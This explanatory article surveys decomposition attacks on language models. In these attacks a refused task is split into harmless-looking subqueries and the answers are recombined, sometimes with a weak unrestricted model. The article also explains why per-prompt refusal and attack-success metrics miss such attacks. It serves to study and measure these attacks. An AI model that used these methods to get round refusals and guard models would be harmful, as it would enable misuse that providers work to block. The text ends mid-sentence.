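# Decomposition attacks: splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking questions

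## What a decomposition attack is

A decomposition attack gets an AI model to help with a task that it would refuse if asked directly. The targets are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their makers train them to refuse requests for help with harmful tasks, such as making weapons or breaking into computers. The attacker avoids making such a request by splitting the task into smaller questions that the model will answer, asking them separately, and combining the answers where neither the model nor the company running it can see them.

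A reply in which the model declines to help is a *refusal*, and a model's *refusal rate* is the share of requests it declines. Many providers (the companies that run the models) add a *guard model*, a separate classifier that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe so that the provider can block the unsafe ones. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the company's first such classifiers for its Claude models cut the success rate of attempts to get past the safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. They also blocked an extra 0.38% of harmless queries, while the newer version blocks 0.05%. Blocking harmless queries by mistake matters here because the questions in a decomposition attack are mostly ones that ordinary users ask too.

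### Split, ask, combine

Suppose a firm gives its staff a language-model assistant that can search the firm's records. The firm is about to open an office in Antwerp, Bergen, Cork or Dresden, and it has instructed the assistant not to reveal which. If an employee asks outright, the assistant refuses to answer. But the firm already does business in all four cities and its staff need to know about ordinary matters there, so the assistant answers questions about leases, permits and job advertisements.

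The employee reasons that a new office needs premises, permission to fit them out, and people to work in them. That gives three *subqueries*, the smaller questions into which an attacker splits the task:

| Subquery | Cities in the reply | City ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Where has the firm signed a lease this year? | Antwerp, Cork, Dresden | Bergen |
| Where has it applied for a building permit? | Bergen, Cork, Dresden | Antwerp |
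| Where is it advertising jobs? | Antwerp, Bergen, Cork | Dresden |

Any one reply leaves three possible cities, any two leave two, and all three leave only Cork. The employee concludes that the next office will be in Cork. That conclusion, which the assistant never wrote, is the *reassembled output*, meaning the final answer or artifact that the attacker builds from the separate replies.

Palisade Research's *Decomposition* calls the stages decomposition, execution and composition. What each party knows changes from one stage to the next, and this causes most of the difficulty of defence.

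During the split, only the attacker's side knows the goal. The attacker can split the task themselves, as the employee did, or use a language model they control. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) automated the whole procedure this way in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*. Their attacking model receives the forbidden question and writes a batch of subqueries, each of which makes sense on its own. It then uses the replies to write another batch, and repeats this for a fixed number of rounds, so the attacker doesn't need to work out the full split beforehand. A typical attack in their experiments took six exchanges.

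Not every task splits well. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) set out four conditions for a valid case while building a test for AI agents, which are models that act through software tools, for instance by querying a database or editing a file. The whole task must be harmful, and it must take several steps that depend on one another. Each step must be harmless on its own. The whole task must also be too hard for a less capable model without safeguards, since otherwise the attacker would have no reason to split it. The condition about harmless steps is easy to break. Kothamasu and colleagues note that a neutral action can become an instruction that a safety filter readily refuses once specific details are added. In the example above, a harmless question about permits reveals the goal if it mentions the unannounced office.

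The frontier model (a highly capable model with safeguards that refuses openly harmful requests) receives only a subquery, without the attacker's goal. The provider can read the subquery and the reply, and a guard model can check both, but they are only about leases. Kothamasu and colleagues showed three current guard models every subtask from 253 harmful tasks, without the parent task or the neighbouring subtasks. The guard models labelled between 96.5% and 97.3% of the subtasks benign. They were not really malfunctioning, since each subtask was meant to be benign on its own.

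Splitting a harmful question does not guarantee that a frontier model will answer the parts. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) put difficult biology questions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. It answered 3% of the questions when they asked directly and 42% of the subqueries when they split the questions. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Kothamasu and colleagues, who used different tasks. An attacker may still get by with only some of the answers. In the office example, two of the three replies already narrowed four cities to two.

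If all the subqueries come from one account, the provider can in principle read them together rather than one exchange at a time, and Brown and colleagues assume that the defender can do this. Even then, the provider has to guess from the questions a goal that the attacker knew from the start.

The provider does not see the attacker combine the replies. In the procedure of Glukhov and colleagues, the attacking model does this on the attacker's machine. It trims each reply to the part relevant to the original question, adds that part to a growing record, and finally answers the original question from the record. With agents, there may be no separate combining step. The effects of each subtask accumulate in the databases, files and message systems the agent works on, and the harm is complete once the last subtask is done.

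### What separates it from a jailbreak

A *jailbreak* is an input that makes a model produce output its safeguards were meant to prevent. For instance, the employee might find a wording that leads the assistant to write "Cork". If the jailbreak works, the forbidden sentence appears in the assistant's reply, where a guard model that reads replies could detect it.

Glukhov and colleagues distinguish decomposition attacks from jailbreaks by the attacker's goal. A jailbreaker wants a particular kind of output and either gets it or doesn't. A decomposition attacker wants to know something and is willing to work it out from the replies, so each reply can help a little without being objectionable. They call this attacker an *inferential adversary* and measure success by how far the replies move the attacker's belief towards the forbidden answer.

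People confuse two kinds of jailbreak with decomposition because they look similar. The first hides a forbidden request in fragments, which the model under attack puts back together and then answers. *DrAttack* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also calls this "decomposition", but what it takes apart is the wording of the request. Anthropic calls attacks of this family "reconstruction attacks", and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper behind the company's newer safeguards, describes them as spreading harmful information over segments of one larger context.

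Anthropic replaced its separate checks on prompts and replies with one classifier that checks each reply together with its prompt. When people hired or invited to attack the system tried again, fewer than half as many attempts succeeded. This fix relies on the request and the forbidden answer appearing in the same exchange, which doesn't happen in any of the employee's three questions.

The other lookalike is gradual escalation. The attacker opens a conversation with something innocuous and moves by small steps towards the forbidden request. Crescendo, a method published in 2024, works this way. As in decomposition, most of the questions look harmless. But escalation needs one continuous conversation, because it relies on the model's earlier replies to shift its behaviour, and it ends with the model producing the forbidden content. The subtasks of Kothamasu and colleagues need no shared conversation,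 so the lease question would get the same reply if nobody had asked about permits.

An attacker can mix methods, for example by using a jailbreak on a subquery that the model refuses, and then the label matters less. But the distinction affects what a defence can achieve, because even a model that resisted every jailbreak would rightly answer the three questions about leases, permits and jobs.

### One guarded model, or two models of unequal strength

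In the office example, one guarded model answers every subquery. Its replies contain everything the conclusion requires, so the attacker only has to draw the inference.

Many harmful tasks cannot be split entirely into harmless questions, because some step remains that a guarded model will refuse however the attacker divides the work. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, showed that an attacker can get around this by adding another model. Such tasks often consist of a part that is hard but harmless and a part that is harmful but easy. The attacker gives the hard part to a frontier model and the easy part to a *weak unrestricted model*, which is less capable, usually runs on the attacker's own computer, and does not refuse. The frontier model would refuse the whole task, and the weak model lacks the ability to do it. In their experiments,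 pairs of this kind succeeded far more often than either model alone.

A small change to the office example shows this. Suppose the employee has no access to the firm's records and must rely on thousands of pages of public filings in Dutch, Norwegian, English and German. Translating the filings and putting them into a table is hard, but no assistant would refuse to do it. Reading the table and writing the announcement that names the city is easy, but it is the one step the firm's assistant is not allowed to do. A weak unrestricted model has no such instruction and is capable enough to do it.

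The two forms overlap. Glukhov and colleagues had a single guarded model answer all the subqueries, but they also used a small model to write the questions and draw the conclusion. The forms differ in how much the attacker leaves to the weak model. In the one-model form, the weak model has to infer an answer from replies that already contain the substance, while in the two-model form it has to produce the objectionable part itself.

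Either way one has to ask what the frontier model contributed, since an attacker who could have finished the task anyway has gained nothing from it. *Uplift* is the name for this contribution: what the attacker achieves with the frontier model beyond what the attacker achieves without it. Brown and colleagues compute it over a set of harmful tasks T as

uplift(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T),

where r_attack is the share of tasks that the attack completes correctly and r_weak is the share that the weak model completes when the attacker simply asks it. An employee with no information would name the right city one time in four. With the three replies the employee names it every time, an uplift of 75 percentage points. If the employee had already seen the signed contract for the Cork office, the same three replies would give an uplift of zero. So uplift depends on who is asking as well as on what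 the model has said, which makes it awkward to read off a transcript.

Jones and colleagues face a version of the same difficulty. An attacker who could write the harmful output unaided could "misuse" any model by having it copy the text, which would prove nothing about the model. They therefore consider attackers with limits, and describe two situations where such limits apply. In the first, the attacker wants to automate the work and has to settle on a strategy in advance. In the second, models have become more capable than people, so no human attacker could produce the output alone. Their experiments mostly concern automation.

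### Where the idea came from

Splitting questions began as a way to make models more useful. Researchers found that a language model often does better on a complicated problem when somebody breaks it into simpler ones, and in 2023 one group had a model answer the subquestions in separate contexts to make its reasoning more faithful. Problem-splitting is *dual-use*, meaning that it serves both legitimate and harmful purposes.

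Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, seem to have been the first to set out the harmful use as a general problem. They called the inputs *mosaic prompts*. Their subject was censorship, by which they meant any mechanism that checks the text going into or coming out of a model and replaces what the provider does not permit. Against such mechanisms they offered a short argument from the way meaning is built up. One can write a complex forbidden text w as

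w = S({e₁, e₂, …, eₙ}),

where the e's are simpler expressions and S is the structure that joins them. If one divides finely enough, the expressions have to be permissible, because a model that may not produce them would be of no use to anybody; in the extreme case they are single letters. A user can obtain each expression in a separate context. The mechanism that checks one of them has access neither to the others nor to S, and so it can certify every piece without learning anything about the whole.

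An attacker can't obtain a secret by asking a model for the letters of the alphabet, because anyone who knows how to order them already knows the secret. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge this limit to their own argument. A decomposition attack works only when the pieces are small enough for the model to allow but large enough to give the attacker new information, and when the attacker knows or can find out how to combine them. Whether a forbidden task can be split this way depends on the task, and their 2023 paper leaves that to be settled case by case. They also credit Isaac Asimov with an earlier version of the idea. His fictional Three Laws of Robotics forbid a robot to harm a human being, but he described a loophole in which several robots each perform an act that looks innocent to them and together poison someone.

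A revised version, *Position* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), pointed out that two 2023 studies of phishing (fraud using counterfeit messages and websites) had already used the method without remarking on it. But neither version measured how well mosaic prompting works in general or how much it helps an attacker.

Two papers took that up in 2024. The 2023 argument had assumed that a single censored model could do every part of the task. Jones and colleagues cite that argument and extend it by letting a weak model do the parts that are easy and harmful. Glukhov, with a partly different group of co-authors, named the one-model version a "decomposition attack" and tested it against an established jailbreak on multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Neither paper could score attacks by the frontier model's replies alone. Jones and colleagues judged the finished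 product, whichever model had written it last, and Glukhov and colleagues compared the attacking model's confidence in the right answer before and after it asked its questions.

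## Why refusal rates and attack success rates miss it

Most published safety figures for language models come from scoring replies one at a time. A tester sends prompts, decides whether each reply is acceptable, and reports the share that are not. A decomposition attack can go undetected in such a test even if the tester judges every reply correctly.

### How a per-prompt test works

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a current test of this kind, run on eight models that anyone can download. It starts from 264 prompts that ask for something harmful, 24 for each of eleven hazards such as violent crime or invasion of privacy. The testers send the model each prompt as it stands, along with versions rewritten using known jailbreak techniques. Every prompt goes into a fresh session, so each test case is one prompt and one reply.

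An automated judge then gives each reply two marks from 0 to 2, one for treating the harmful act as acceptable and one for giving practical help with it. A clear refusal gets 0 on both. For most of the hazards, a 2 on either mark makes the reply a violation. The *attack success rate* is the share of violations among the replies to the rewritten prompts:

attack success rate = violating replies / all replies to rewritten prompts.

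The attack success rate across all eight models was 18.7%, compared with 11.1% for the original prompts. Testers measure a refusal rate in much the same way, but they count refusals instead.

Suppose a tester runs this test on the office assistant from the earlier example, using four prompts: the question about the new office and the three about leases, permits and jobs. The assistant refuses to name the new office and answers the other three questions, each with a list of three cities. No reply gives away the location on its own, so the judge marks no violations. The assistant has a refusal rate of 100% on the forbidden question and an attack success rate of 0%, even though the person who asked can tell from the three lists together that the office will be in Cork.

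The score would be the same if three employees had each asked one question and never shared the replies, although none of them would then know the city. The procedure does not record whether one person has all three replies, which is the difference between the two cases.

A more accurate judge would not help. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the judge J that testers use from the true criterion s, which would give the right verdict on every reply. Both assign 0 or 1 to a single reply R to a harmful request P, written J(R; P) and s(R; P). In a decomposition attack, the harm is a property of the whole set of replies, which one could write as h(R₁, R₂, …, Rₙ). In the office example, s is 0 for each of the three replies but h is 1 for the three together, so even a judge that always matched s would miss the harm.

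Maple and colleagues leave longer conversations and tool-using agents out of this release. They cite tests of web agents as a reminder that a metric should match the attacker's complete objective.

### A wrong label, a harmless prompt, or a harmful combination

When a guard model labels an exchange safe and someone later uses the reply to do harm, the label is not always a mistake, but sometimes it is. For example, the guard model might miss the word "Cork" in the assistant's reply. Judges of this kind make many errors. On a hand-labelled sample, the judge in the MLCommons test passed 16.4% of the violating replies and flagged 37.9% of the acceptable ones.

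Chouldechova and colleagues show how such errors feed into the published rate. If α is the true share of successful attacks, the rate one should expect to measure is

expected rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real violations that the judge catches and FPR is the share of acceptable replies that it flags by mistake. With the sample's error rates (TPR 83.6%, FPR 37.9%), the expected rate could never fall below 37.9%, even for a model that never misbehaved. Yet the measured rate under attack was 18.7%. The hand-labelled replies were presumably harder to judge than most of the replies in the test, and a single pair of error rates evidently doesn't describe this judge. Still, these are errors that a better judge could reduce.

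In other cases the label is right and the answer does no harm. A manager who is refitting the Bergen office asks where the firm has applied for building permits, and the assistant answers. If testers put such a question on a list of harmful prompts, the mistake is theirs. Chouldechova and colleagues went through a published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts and looked closely at the ten about political activities. They judged that answering would clearly violate the provider's policy in one case, would be borderline in seven, and would clearly be fine in two. Testers need a better list, because a model that answers the harmless prompts looks unsafe for no good reason.

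Now suppose the employee who wants to find out about the new office asks about permits in exactly the manager's words. A classifier that reads only this exchange receives the same input in both cases, so it can stop the employee only by stopping the manager too. The harm lies in what the employee does with this reply and two others. Distinguishing the employee from the manager therefore takes information from outside the exchange, such as the other questions or the result that the employee is putting together.

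### What DecompBench found

Kothamasu and colleagues built their benchmark, DecompBench, to look at the result, and presented it in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. It has 253 harmful tasks for AI agents inside a simulated company with databases, code repositories, file storage and a messaging system. The tasks fall into eight categories, including data theft, financial crime and tampering with audit records.

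Kothamasu and colleagues built each task from small actions so that it could be split. They catalogued 335 neutral actions, such as querying a database or posting a message, and wrote 101 templates by hand, each a graph in which later steps need the output of earlier ones. They then filled the templates with suitable actions and invented names to make the final tasks. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, split each task into three to nine subtasks, with an average of about six and a total of 1,522.

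The researchers gave each agent every harmful task in two forms, whole as a single prompt and split into subtasks given in order. In the split form, they cleared the conversation history after each subtask, as if each one had come from a new account, and only changes to files and databases carried over.

Afterwards the researchers inspected the environment. About three quarters of their checks were fixed rules, such as whether a particular row had appeared in a table. A language model did the rest, judging such things as whether a document was plausible, and it agreed with a human in 91% of a sample of 150. A task was a full success only if it passed every check. DecompBench calls the share of full successes the attack success rate, the same name Maple and colleagues use, but here an attack can succeed without any single reply looking harmful.

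| Agent | Refused, whole task | Refused, split task | Full success, whole task | Full success, split task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 64.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

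Six of the seven agents refused between 88.3% and 96.4% of the whole tasks but only 5.5% to 16.6% of the split ones. Their full success rate rose from at most 2.8% to between 42.7% and 68.3%. The seventh, Qwen3-Coder-30B, is a small open model from Alibaba that refused less than a quarter of the whole tasks, so splitting them could not lower its refusal rate as much.

The drop in refusals is more striking because the researchers counted a split task as refused if the agent declined any of its subtasks. An agent given six subtasks had six chances to refuse, but it usually declined none of them.

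Guard models would not have helped much, since they labelled about 97% of the subtasks benign. A human annotator agreed with their labels on 95% to 99% of a sample of 150. But GPT-4o was instructed to write subtasks that would look innocent when read alone, and the guard models were given only the wording, not the files and records the agent would act on. Some labels may therefore fit the wording but not the action, and the published figures do not show how many.

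When split tasks failed, the agent had usually attempted them and made mistakes. Depending on the agent, between 67.9% and 97.2% of the failures were capability failures, with no refusal. On one task, GPT-5-mini tried to write records into a table but mistyped a column name in one attempt, formatted a value incorrectly in another, and ran out of steps before adding a row. On another task, it misread a reply from a simulated colleague and passed the wrong value on to every later subtask. Of GPT-5-mini's capability failures, 57% first went wrong in the last third of the sequence.

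This makes a low attack success rate ambiguous. GPT-5.6-sol completed 20 percentage points fewer of the split tasks than GPT-5-mini but refused only 11 points more. Claude Opus 5 completed 25 points fewer than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and refused 8 points more. In both cases, refusals can explain only part of the gap. After reading the records, Kothamasu and colleagues attributed the newer models' failures to overthinking. A developer could fix that without considering safety, and the attack success rate would probably go up.

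### How much of the gain comes from splitting

The fall in refusals is hard to dispute, but the rise in success is harder to interpret, because splitting a task removes the signs of harm and also makes the work easier. Each step is short, and GPT-4o has already done the planning.

The results for whole tasks suggest that the second effect matters a good deal. GPT-5-mini did not refuse about 12% of the whole tasks, roughly 30 per run, but it completed none of them. Four other agents also completed none of the whole tasks they did not refuse. These tasks may have been unusual, but if refusal had been the only obstacle, one would expect a few successes. Qwen3-Coder-30B rarely refused, so it provides a larger sample. Excluding refusals, it completed about 21% of the whole tasks and about 33% of the split ones.

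Kothamasu and colleagues also tested a weak unrestricted model, a small Llama model with its refusals removed. It refused none of the whole tasks and completed none, passing 5.9% of the individual checks, which shows that the whole tasks were too hard for it. But they did not give it the split tasks, and an attacker who already has a list of subtasks could give the list to either model.

The missing figure could change the conclusion a lot. For example, GPT-5-mini's 68% would be an uplift of 28 percentage points if the weak model had completed 40% of the split tasks, and 68 points if the weak model had completed none. The published results are compatible with both. Testing harmless tasks both whole and split would also have helped, because it would show how much splitting improves an agent's work when there is nothing to refuse.

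The results also depend on the choice of tasks. Kothamasu and colleagues ran three of their agents on MT-AgentRisk, an earlier benchmark that spreads existing harmful tasks over several turns. GPT-5-mini's refusal rate fell from 46.0% to 24.4%, and its success rate rose from 32.6% to 48.5%. These changes are in the same direction as those on DecompBench but much smaller. DecompBench's tasks were designed to split cleanly, whereas a real attacker usually has a particular goal and must split it even if it splits badly.

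### Grading the joined text

In DecompBench, researchers can look in the database for the row the attacker wanted. If the attacker wants information or a piece of writing, there is no such row. A common substitute is to join the answers and ask whether the resulting text looks harmful.

Srivastav and Zhang (2025), in *Safe in Isolation, Dangerous Together*, did this with 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a widely used test set. They had one model split each request into subqueries, answer them one by one, and combine the answers into a final text, with a separate role for each step. They tested six models, five of them small open ones. The sixth, GPT-3.5-Turbo, complied with 9% of the requests when asked directly, but the three-role method succeeded on 95.4% of them. The method's lowest success rate among the six models was 77.5%.

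The result depends heavily on how "successful" was defined. Another language model judged each attempt from the original request and the final text. It was instructed to count a success if the text addressed the request in any way, including through fiction or with disclaimers. Only an explicit refusal or a completely unrelated answer counted as a failure.

Under this rule, a text that placed the new office "in one of the cities where the firm already does business" would count as a success, although the employee would learn nothing new from it. A confident but wrong "Bergen" would also count as a success, and both would get the same score as "Cork".

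It also can't show whether the answers to the subqueries contributed anything. The combining model had the original request as well as the answers, and Srivastav and Zhang write that it reinterpreted harmless material into a harmful whole rather than simply joining it up. The model may have needed the answers, or the role it was given may have been enough to get past its training, which would make this closer to a jailbreak of the last step. Giving the model the request with no answers, or with irrelevant ones, would have helped to settle this. Either way, the forbidden text appeared in a guarded model's own output, where a guard model could have checked it.

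Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Task-Level Vulnerabilities*, report success rates about 10% higher than those of the best earlier attacks. They also found that the responses from their attack were more detailed and informative, which they attribute to combining the replies to several queries. That is plausible, but a detailed answer can still be wrong, and a long one has room for more errors. To know whether the attacker is better off, one needs to check the answer and work out the uplift.

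There is some evidence that how harmful a reply looks doesn't always match how useful it is to an attacker. *Confusion is the Final Barrier* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested models' dangerous knowledge separately from their susceptibility to jailbreaks and found that the two did not match. It also found that language-model judges tend to judge harm by toxic wording. Such a judge would be poorly suited to decomposition attacks, where the most useful replies may be dry and factual. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) adds that automated judges use different definitions of success, so an attack can look stronger or weaker depending on which judge researchers choose.

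Then there is the number of tries. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) treats this as a separate matter from the accuracy of the judge, and it can swamp everything else. If an attempt succeeds one time in a hundred and the attacker makes K attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99^K,

which is 98% for K = 392. Chouldechova and colleagues chose that number because one published comparison had allowed a new method the best of 392 replies and its rival only one. They also showed how far mere repetition goes. When they sent plain, unaltered prompts to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, with its randomness turned up, at least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the prompts. The best jailbreak in an earlier study of that model had reached 88%.

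Decomposition attacks call a model many times by design. Srivastav and Zhang's baseline is a single direct request, so their comparison doesn't show how much of the difference repeated attempts alone would have produced. A fairer baseline would allow as many direct attempts as the decomposition attack makes calls.

Brown and colleagues' measure of uplift and Glukhov and colleagues' measure of belief don't depend on how the text looks. But both require a correct answer to score against, which is easier to find for exam questions than for open-ended harmful requests.

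### What refusal tests do measure

Refusal tests measure resistance to direct requests. In the MLCommons test, models gave violating replies to 1.6% of plain prompts about violent crime and 3.7% of those about weapons of mass destruction and the like. Maple and colleagues conclude from such low figures that the models refuse plainly stated requests of these kinds. That seems right, even allowing for an unreliable judge.

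Many people who want to misuse a model will ask it directly. A refusal stops those who don't try anything else, and it forces the rest to split the task, or to give up if it can't be split. Qwen3-Coder-30B has little resistance to direct requests. It completed 15.7% of DecompBench's tasks from a single prompt, so an attacker using it could have skipped the splitting for those tasks.

Developers therefore have reason to keep publishing these figures. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 kept a high rate of harmless responses to harmful single-turn requests. This agrees with DecompBench, where the same model refused more of the whole tasks than any other agent. In September 2026, Anthropic was still reporting how often a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, refused malicious coding and computer-use requests. Anthropic also tests multi-turn conversations, which catches gradual escalation but not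 an attacker who opens a new session for each subtask.

Refusal rates on whole tasks carry some information about refusal rates on split ones. DecompBench's seven agents rank in nearly the same order on both kinds of task, with only neighbours changing places. Seven agents are not many, and the newer ones may simply be better at noticing misuse of any sort. Still, someone choosing between two models could reasonably guess from a refusal test which would refuse split tasks more often, though not how often. Claude Opus 5 refused 96.4% of the tasks when they were whole and 14.6% when they were split.

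## Pairing a safe frontier model with a weaker unrestricted one

DecompBench did not show how much a weak model could have achieved with the same list of subtasks. Jones and colleagues had made that kind of comparison in 2024 to test whether an attacker gains anything by using two models instead of one. The frontier model did the hard, harmless part of each task, and the weak model did the easy, harmful part. The gain varied widely between pairs. With a frontier model's help, one weak model's success rate rose from 2% to 43%, while another's rose by six percentage points, which may have been noise.

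### What counts as misusing a combination

The attacker in their threat model has a set of models M and a test r that recognises the desired output: r(o) is 1 if the output o is what the attacker wants and 0 if it isn't. On each turn n, the attacker a looks at the transcript τ of everything so far and picks a prompt x and a model m:

a(M, τ, r) = (xₙ, mₙ).

The attacker wins if the model's output passes the test. Otherwise the attacker tries again, up to a fixed number of turns. If M contains only one model, the attack is ordinary misuse of that model. In the office example with public filings, M contains the firm's assistant and the employee's own weak model, and each takes one turn.

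An attacker who already had the answer could have any model copy it out, so the question only makes sense for an attacker with limits. Jones and colleagues limited the attacker to one fixed sequence of prompts for each kind of task, run on every case without human help. Their success rates reflect only those prompts, and a more resourceful attacker might do better with the pair or with the frontier model alone. They made only weak attempts at jailbreaking and acknowledge that a stronger jailbreak might beat the pair on some tasks.

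In the version of their paper presented at ICML in 2025, Jones and colleagues call a model safe for a task if it fails to accomplish the task by itself, whether because it refuses or because it isn't good enough. They also considered calling a model safe if it always refuses to produce harmful output. Under that definition, a simple spell-checker would be unsafe because it will correct any text, and a frontier model that refused perfectly would be safe even if it gave existing weak models serious new abilities.

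Under either definition, a combination can become dangerous even if the frontier model stays the same, because somebody else may release a better weak model. Jones and colleagues therefore want developers to keep testing combinations for as long as a model is in use.

### The insecure-code experiment

The task was to write a working program with a particular security flaw, the kind an attacker might try to slip into a shared software project. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, wrote 100 programming exercises at the level of an advanced class. For each exercise, it also listed three flaws that a careful programmer should avoid, which gave 300 cases.

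Jones and colleagues paired five weak models with three Claude 3 models. In each pair, the Claude model wrote an ordinary program without being told about the intended flaw, and the weak model then edited the program to add it. GPT-4 judged the results and counted an attempt as a success only if the program worked and contained the flaw.

In one control, a single model received the whole task in one request. In the other, a single model did both steps, writing the ordinary program and then altering it. The second control kept the split but removed the frontier model, so it shows how much splitting achieves by itself.

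| Weak model | Alone, one request | Alone, both steps | With Claude 3 Opus | Refused when paired with Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 45.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% | 83.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% | 1.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% | 0.0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% | 0.0% |

Claude 3 Opus alone succeeded in 0% of cases under both controls, because it always refused.

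Llama 2 70B shows the clearest result. It refused 46.3% of the single requests, so refusals explain some of its failures there. When it did both steps itself, it refused only 3.0% of the time but still succeeded in just 3.3% of cases. It rarely refused the harmful part, but it could not write a good enough program to start from. Starting from Claude's program raised its success rate by 39.4 percentage points. Splitting the task can't account for that increase, because the control used the same split.

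Mixtral gained much less, going from 25.3% alone to 31.3% with Opus. The reported margins (one standard deviation) are 2.5 and 2.7 points. If the runs are independent, the difference is about 1.6 standard errors, which is weak evidence of any gain. With Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest of the three Claude models, Mixtral scored 24.3%, slightly less than it scored alone.

Mixtral succeeded in 31.3% of cases with Claude's help and 16.3% when it did both steps itself. This 15-point difference is a fair measure of what Claude added to the two-step procedure, but it overstates the uplift because an attacker who had only Mixtral would use the single request, which worked better. Mixtral and Mistral 7B could already complete about a quarter of the cases unaided, so they were not safe models for those cases by the researchers' definition.

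The main weakness of the experiment is its use of GPT-4 as the judge. The roughly 12,000 outputs were too many for experts to check, and some of the researchers found it hard to tell whether a program was correct without help from a language model. GPT-4 may have rated programs too highly when they began as Claude's work. This bias would have to be very large to produce a gap of nearly 40 points, but the smaller differences in the table are less reliable.

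The frontier model's provider sees only a request for an ordinary program. Jones and colleagues suggest that code-hosting sites could use frontier models to look for planted flaws. This might work for flaws an attacker uploads, but not for anything the attacker uses privately.

### Other tasks, and what happens as models improve

The same division of labour worked for images. DALL-E 3, an OpenAI image generator, made an innocuous picture, and an older downloadable model made it sexually explicit. On three sets of 100 prompts, the pair succeeded 14%, 30% and 54% of the time, while neither model alone exceeded 12% on any set. The researchers labelled the images without knowing which system had made them, so the result doesn't depend on a language model's judgement.

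Some tasks can't be split up in any obvious way. For these, Jones and colleagues had the weak model propose three related harmless tasks, which the frontier model solved. They then gave the solutions to the weak model as worked examples. On 130 requests for hacking scripts, Mixtral's success rate rose from 10.8% to 21.5% with help from Claude 3 Opus.

Jones and colleagues used the same procedure for tweets meant to turn a particular reader against a politician, with GPT-4 playing the reader. Mistral 7B succeeded 47.3% of the time from a single request, 68.0% when it did every step itself, and 71.7% with Opus. Nearly all the gain came from the procedure, and the 3.7 points Opus added could be noise. When the tweets had to work on two simulated readers at once, the figures were 17.7%, 25.3% and 33.7%, so Opus added 8.4 points. Jones and colleagues take this as a sign that a frontier model matters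 more when the task is harder, which is plausible but rests on only two comparisons.

They also conclude that the danger grows as either model improves. Their figures support this more strongly for the weak model than for the frontier model. With Llama 2 70B as the partner, replacing Claude 3 Haiku with Claude 3 Opus raised the success rate only from 39.0% to 42.7%. With Opus as the partner, replacing Llama 2 13B with the 70B version raised it from 4.0% to 42.7%.

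Much of that second jump occurred because the 13B model refused most of the requests to add a flaw. But even excluding refusals, the success rates with Opus were roughly 18%, 25% and 43% for the three Llama models, from smallest to largest, so the larger models also made better use of Claude's programs. Mistral 7B, however, beat the larger Mixtral in all three pairings.

A more capable weak model can do more with a frontier model's help, but it also needs less help. Once it can do a harmful task alone, the frontier model adds no uplift on that task, and the weak model is dangerous by itself. As weak models improve, uplift on any fixed task therefore probably rises and later falls.

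The weak models available to attackers are improving. Many are *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that users can remove safeguards from these much more easily than from models that stay on a company's servers. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), advanced open-weight models tend to lag the proprietary frontier by only several months. An attacker's weak model may soon do today's tasks alone, but by then the frontier model will be able to help with harder ones.

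An attacker can also use a frontier model to train the weak one. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, trained open-weight models on a frontier model's answers to harmless questions from a field close to the harmful one. They measured how much of the gap between weak and strong this closed:

share of gap recovered = (m(F) − m(W)) / (m(S) − m(W)),

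where m is a score for the quality of the answers, W is the weak model, F is the same model after training, and S is a strong model without effective safeguards. On hazardous chemistry tasks, a Llama model recovered about 39% of the gap to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This isn't a decomposition attack, since nobody splits the harmful task. It has a similar effect, though, and after the training the attacker no longer needs the frontier model at all.

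### Letting the weak model decide what to ask

A fixed script can't react when something goes wrong. *Divide, Consult, Conquer* (Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues, Microsoft, September 2026) has the weak model direct the work instead. The weak model works on a task in rounds, running commands and reading the results, and can ask a frontier model a question when it gets stuck. Each question opens a new session, so the frontier model receives neither the task nor the earlier questions. The paper calls this *capability laundering*.

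The weak model relies on a good deal of software, known as a harness, which keeps its notes, executes its commands and helps it recover from mistakes. Such software could make a weak model more successful even if it never asked for help. To separate the two effects, Russinovich and colleagues ran security tasks under four conditions:

- **Raw frontier:** the frontier model receives the whole task.
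- **Aligned frontier:** it receives the whole task plus an added prompt that tells it to refuse offensive security work.
- **Harness only:** the weak model has the software but can't ask questions.
- **Assisted:** the weak model has the same software and can ask the frontier model, which receives the added prompt with every question.

Each condition allowed up to three attempts at a task, and one success was enough. A task became a candidate for uplift only if the raw frontier model solved it, the aligned frontier model explicitly refused it, and the weak model failed every attempt with the harness only. For a weak model m, a frontier model f and a benchmark B, the set of candidates is

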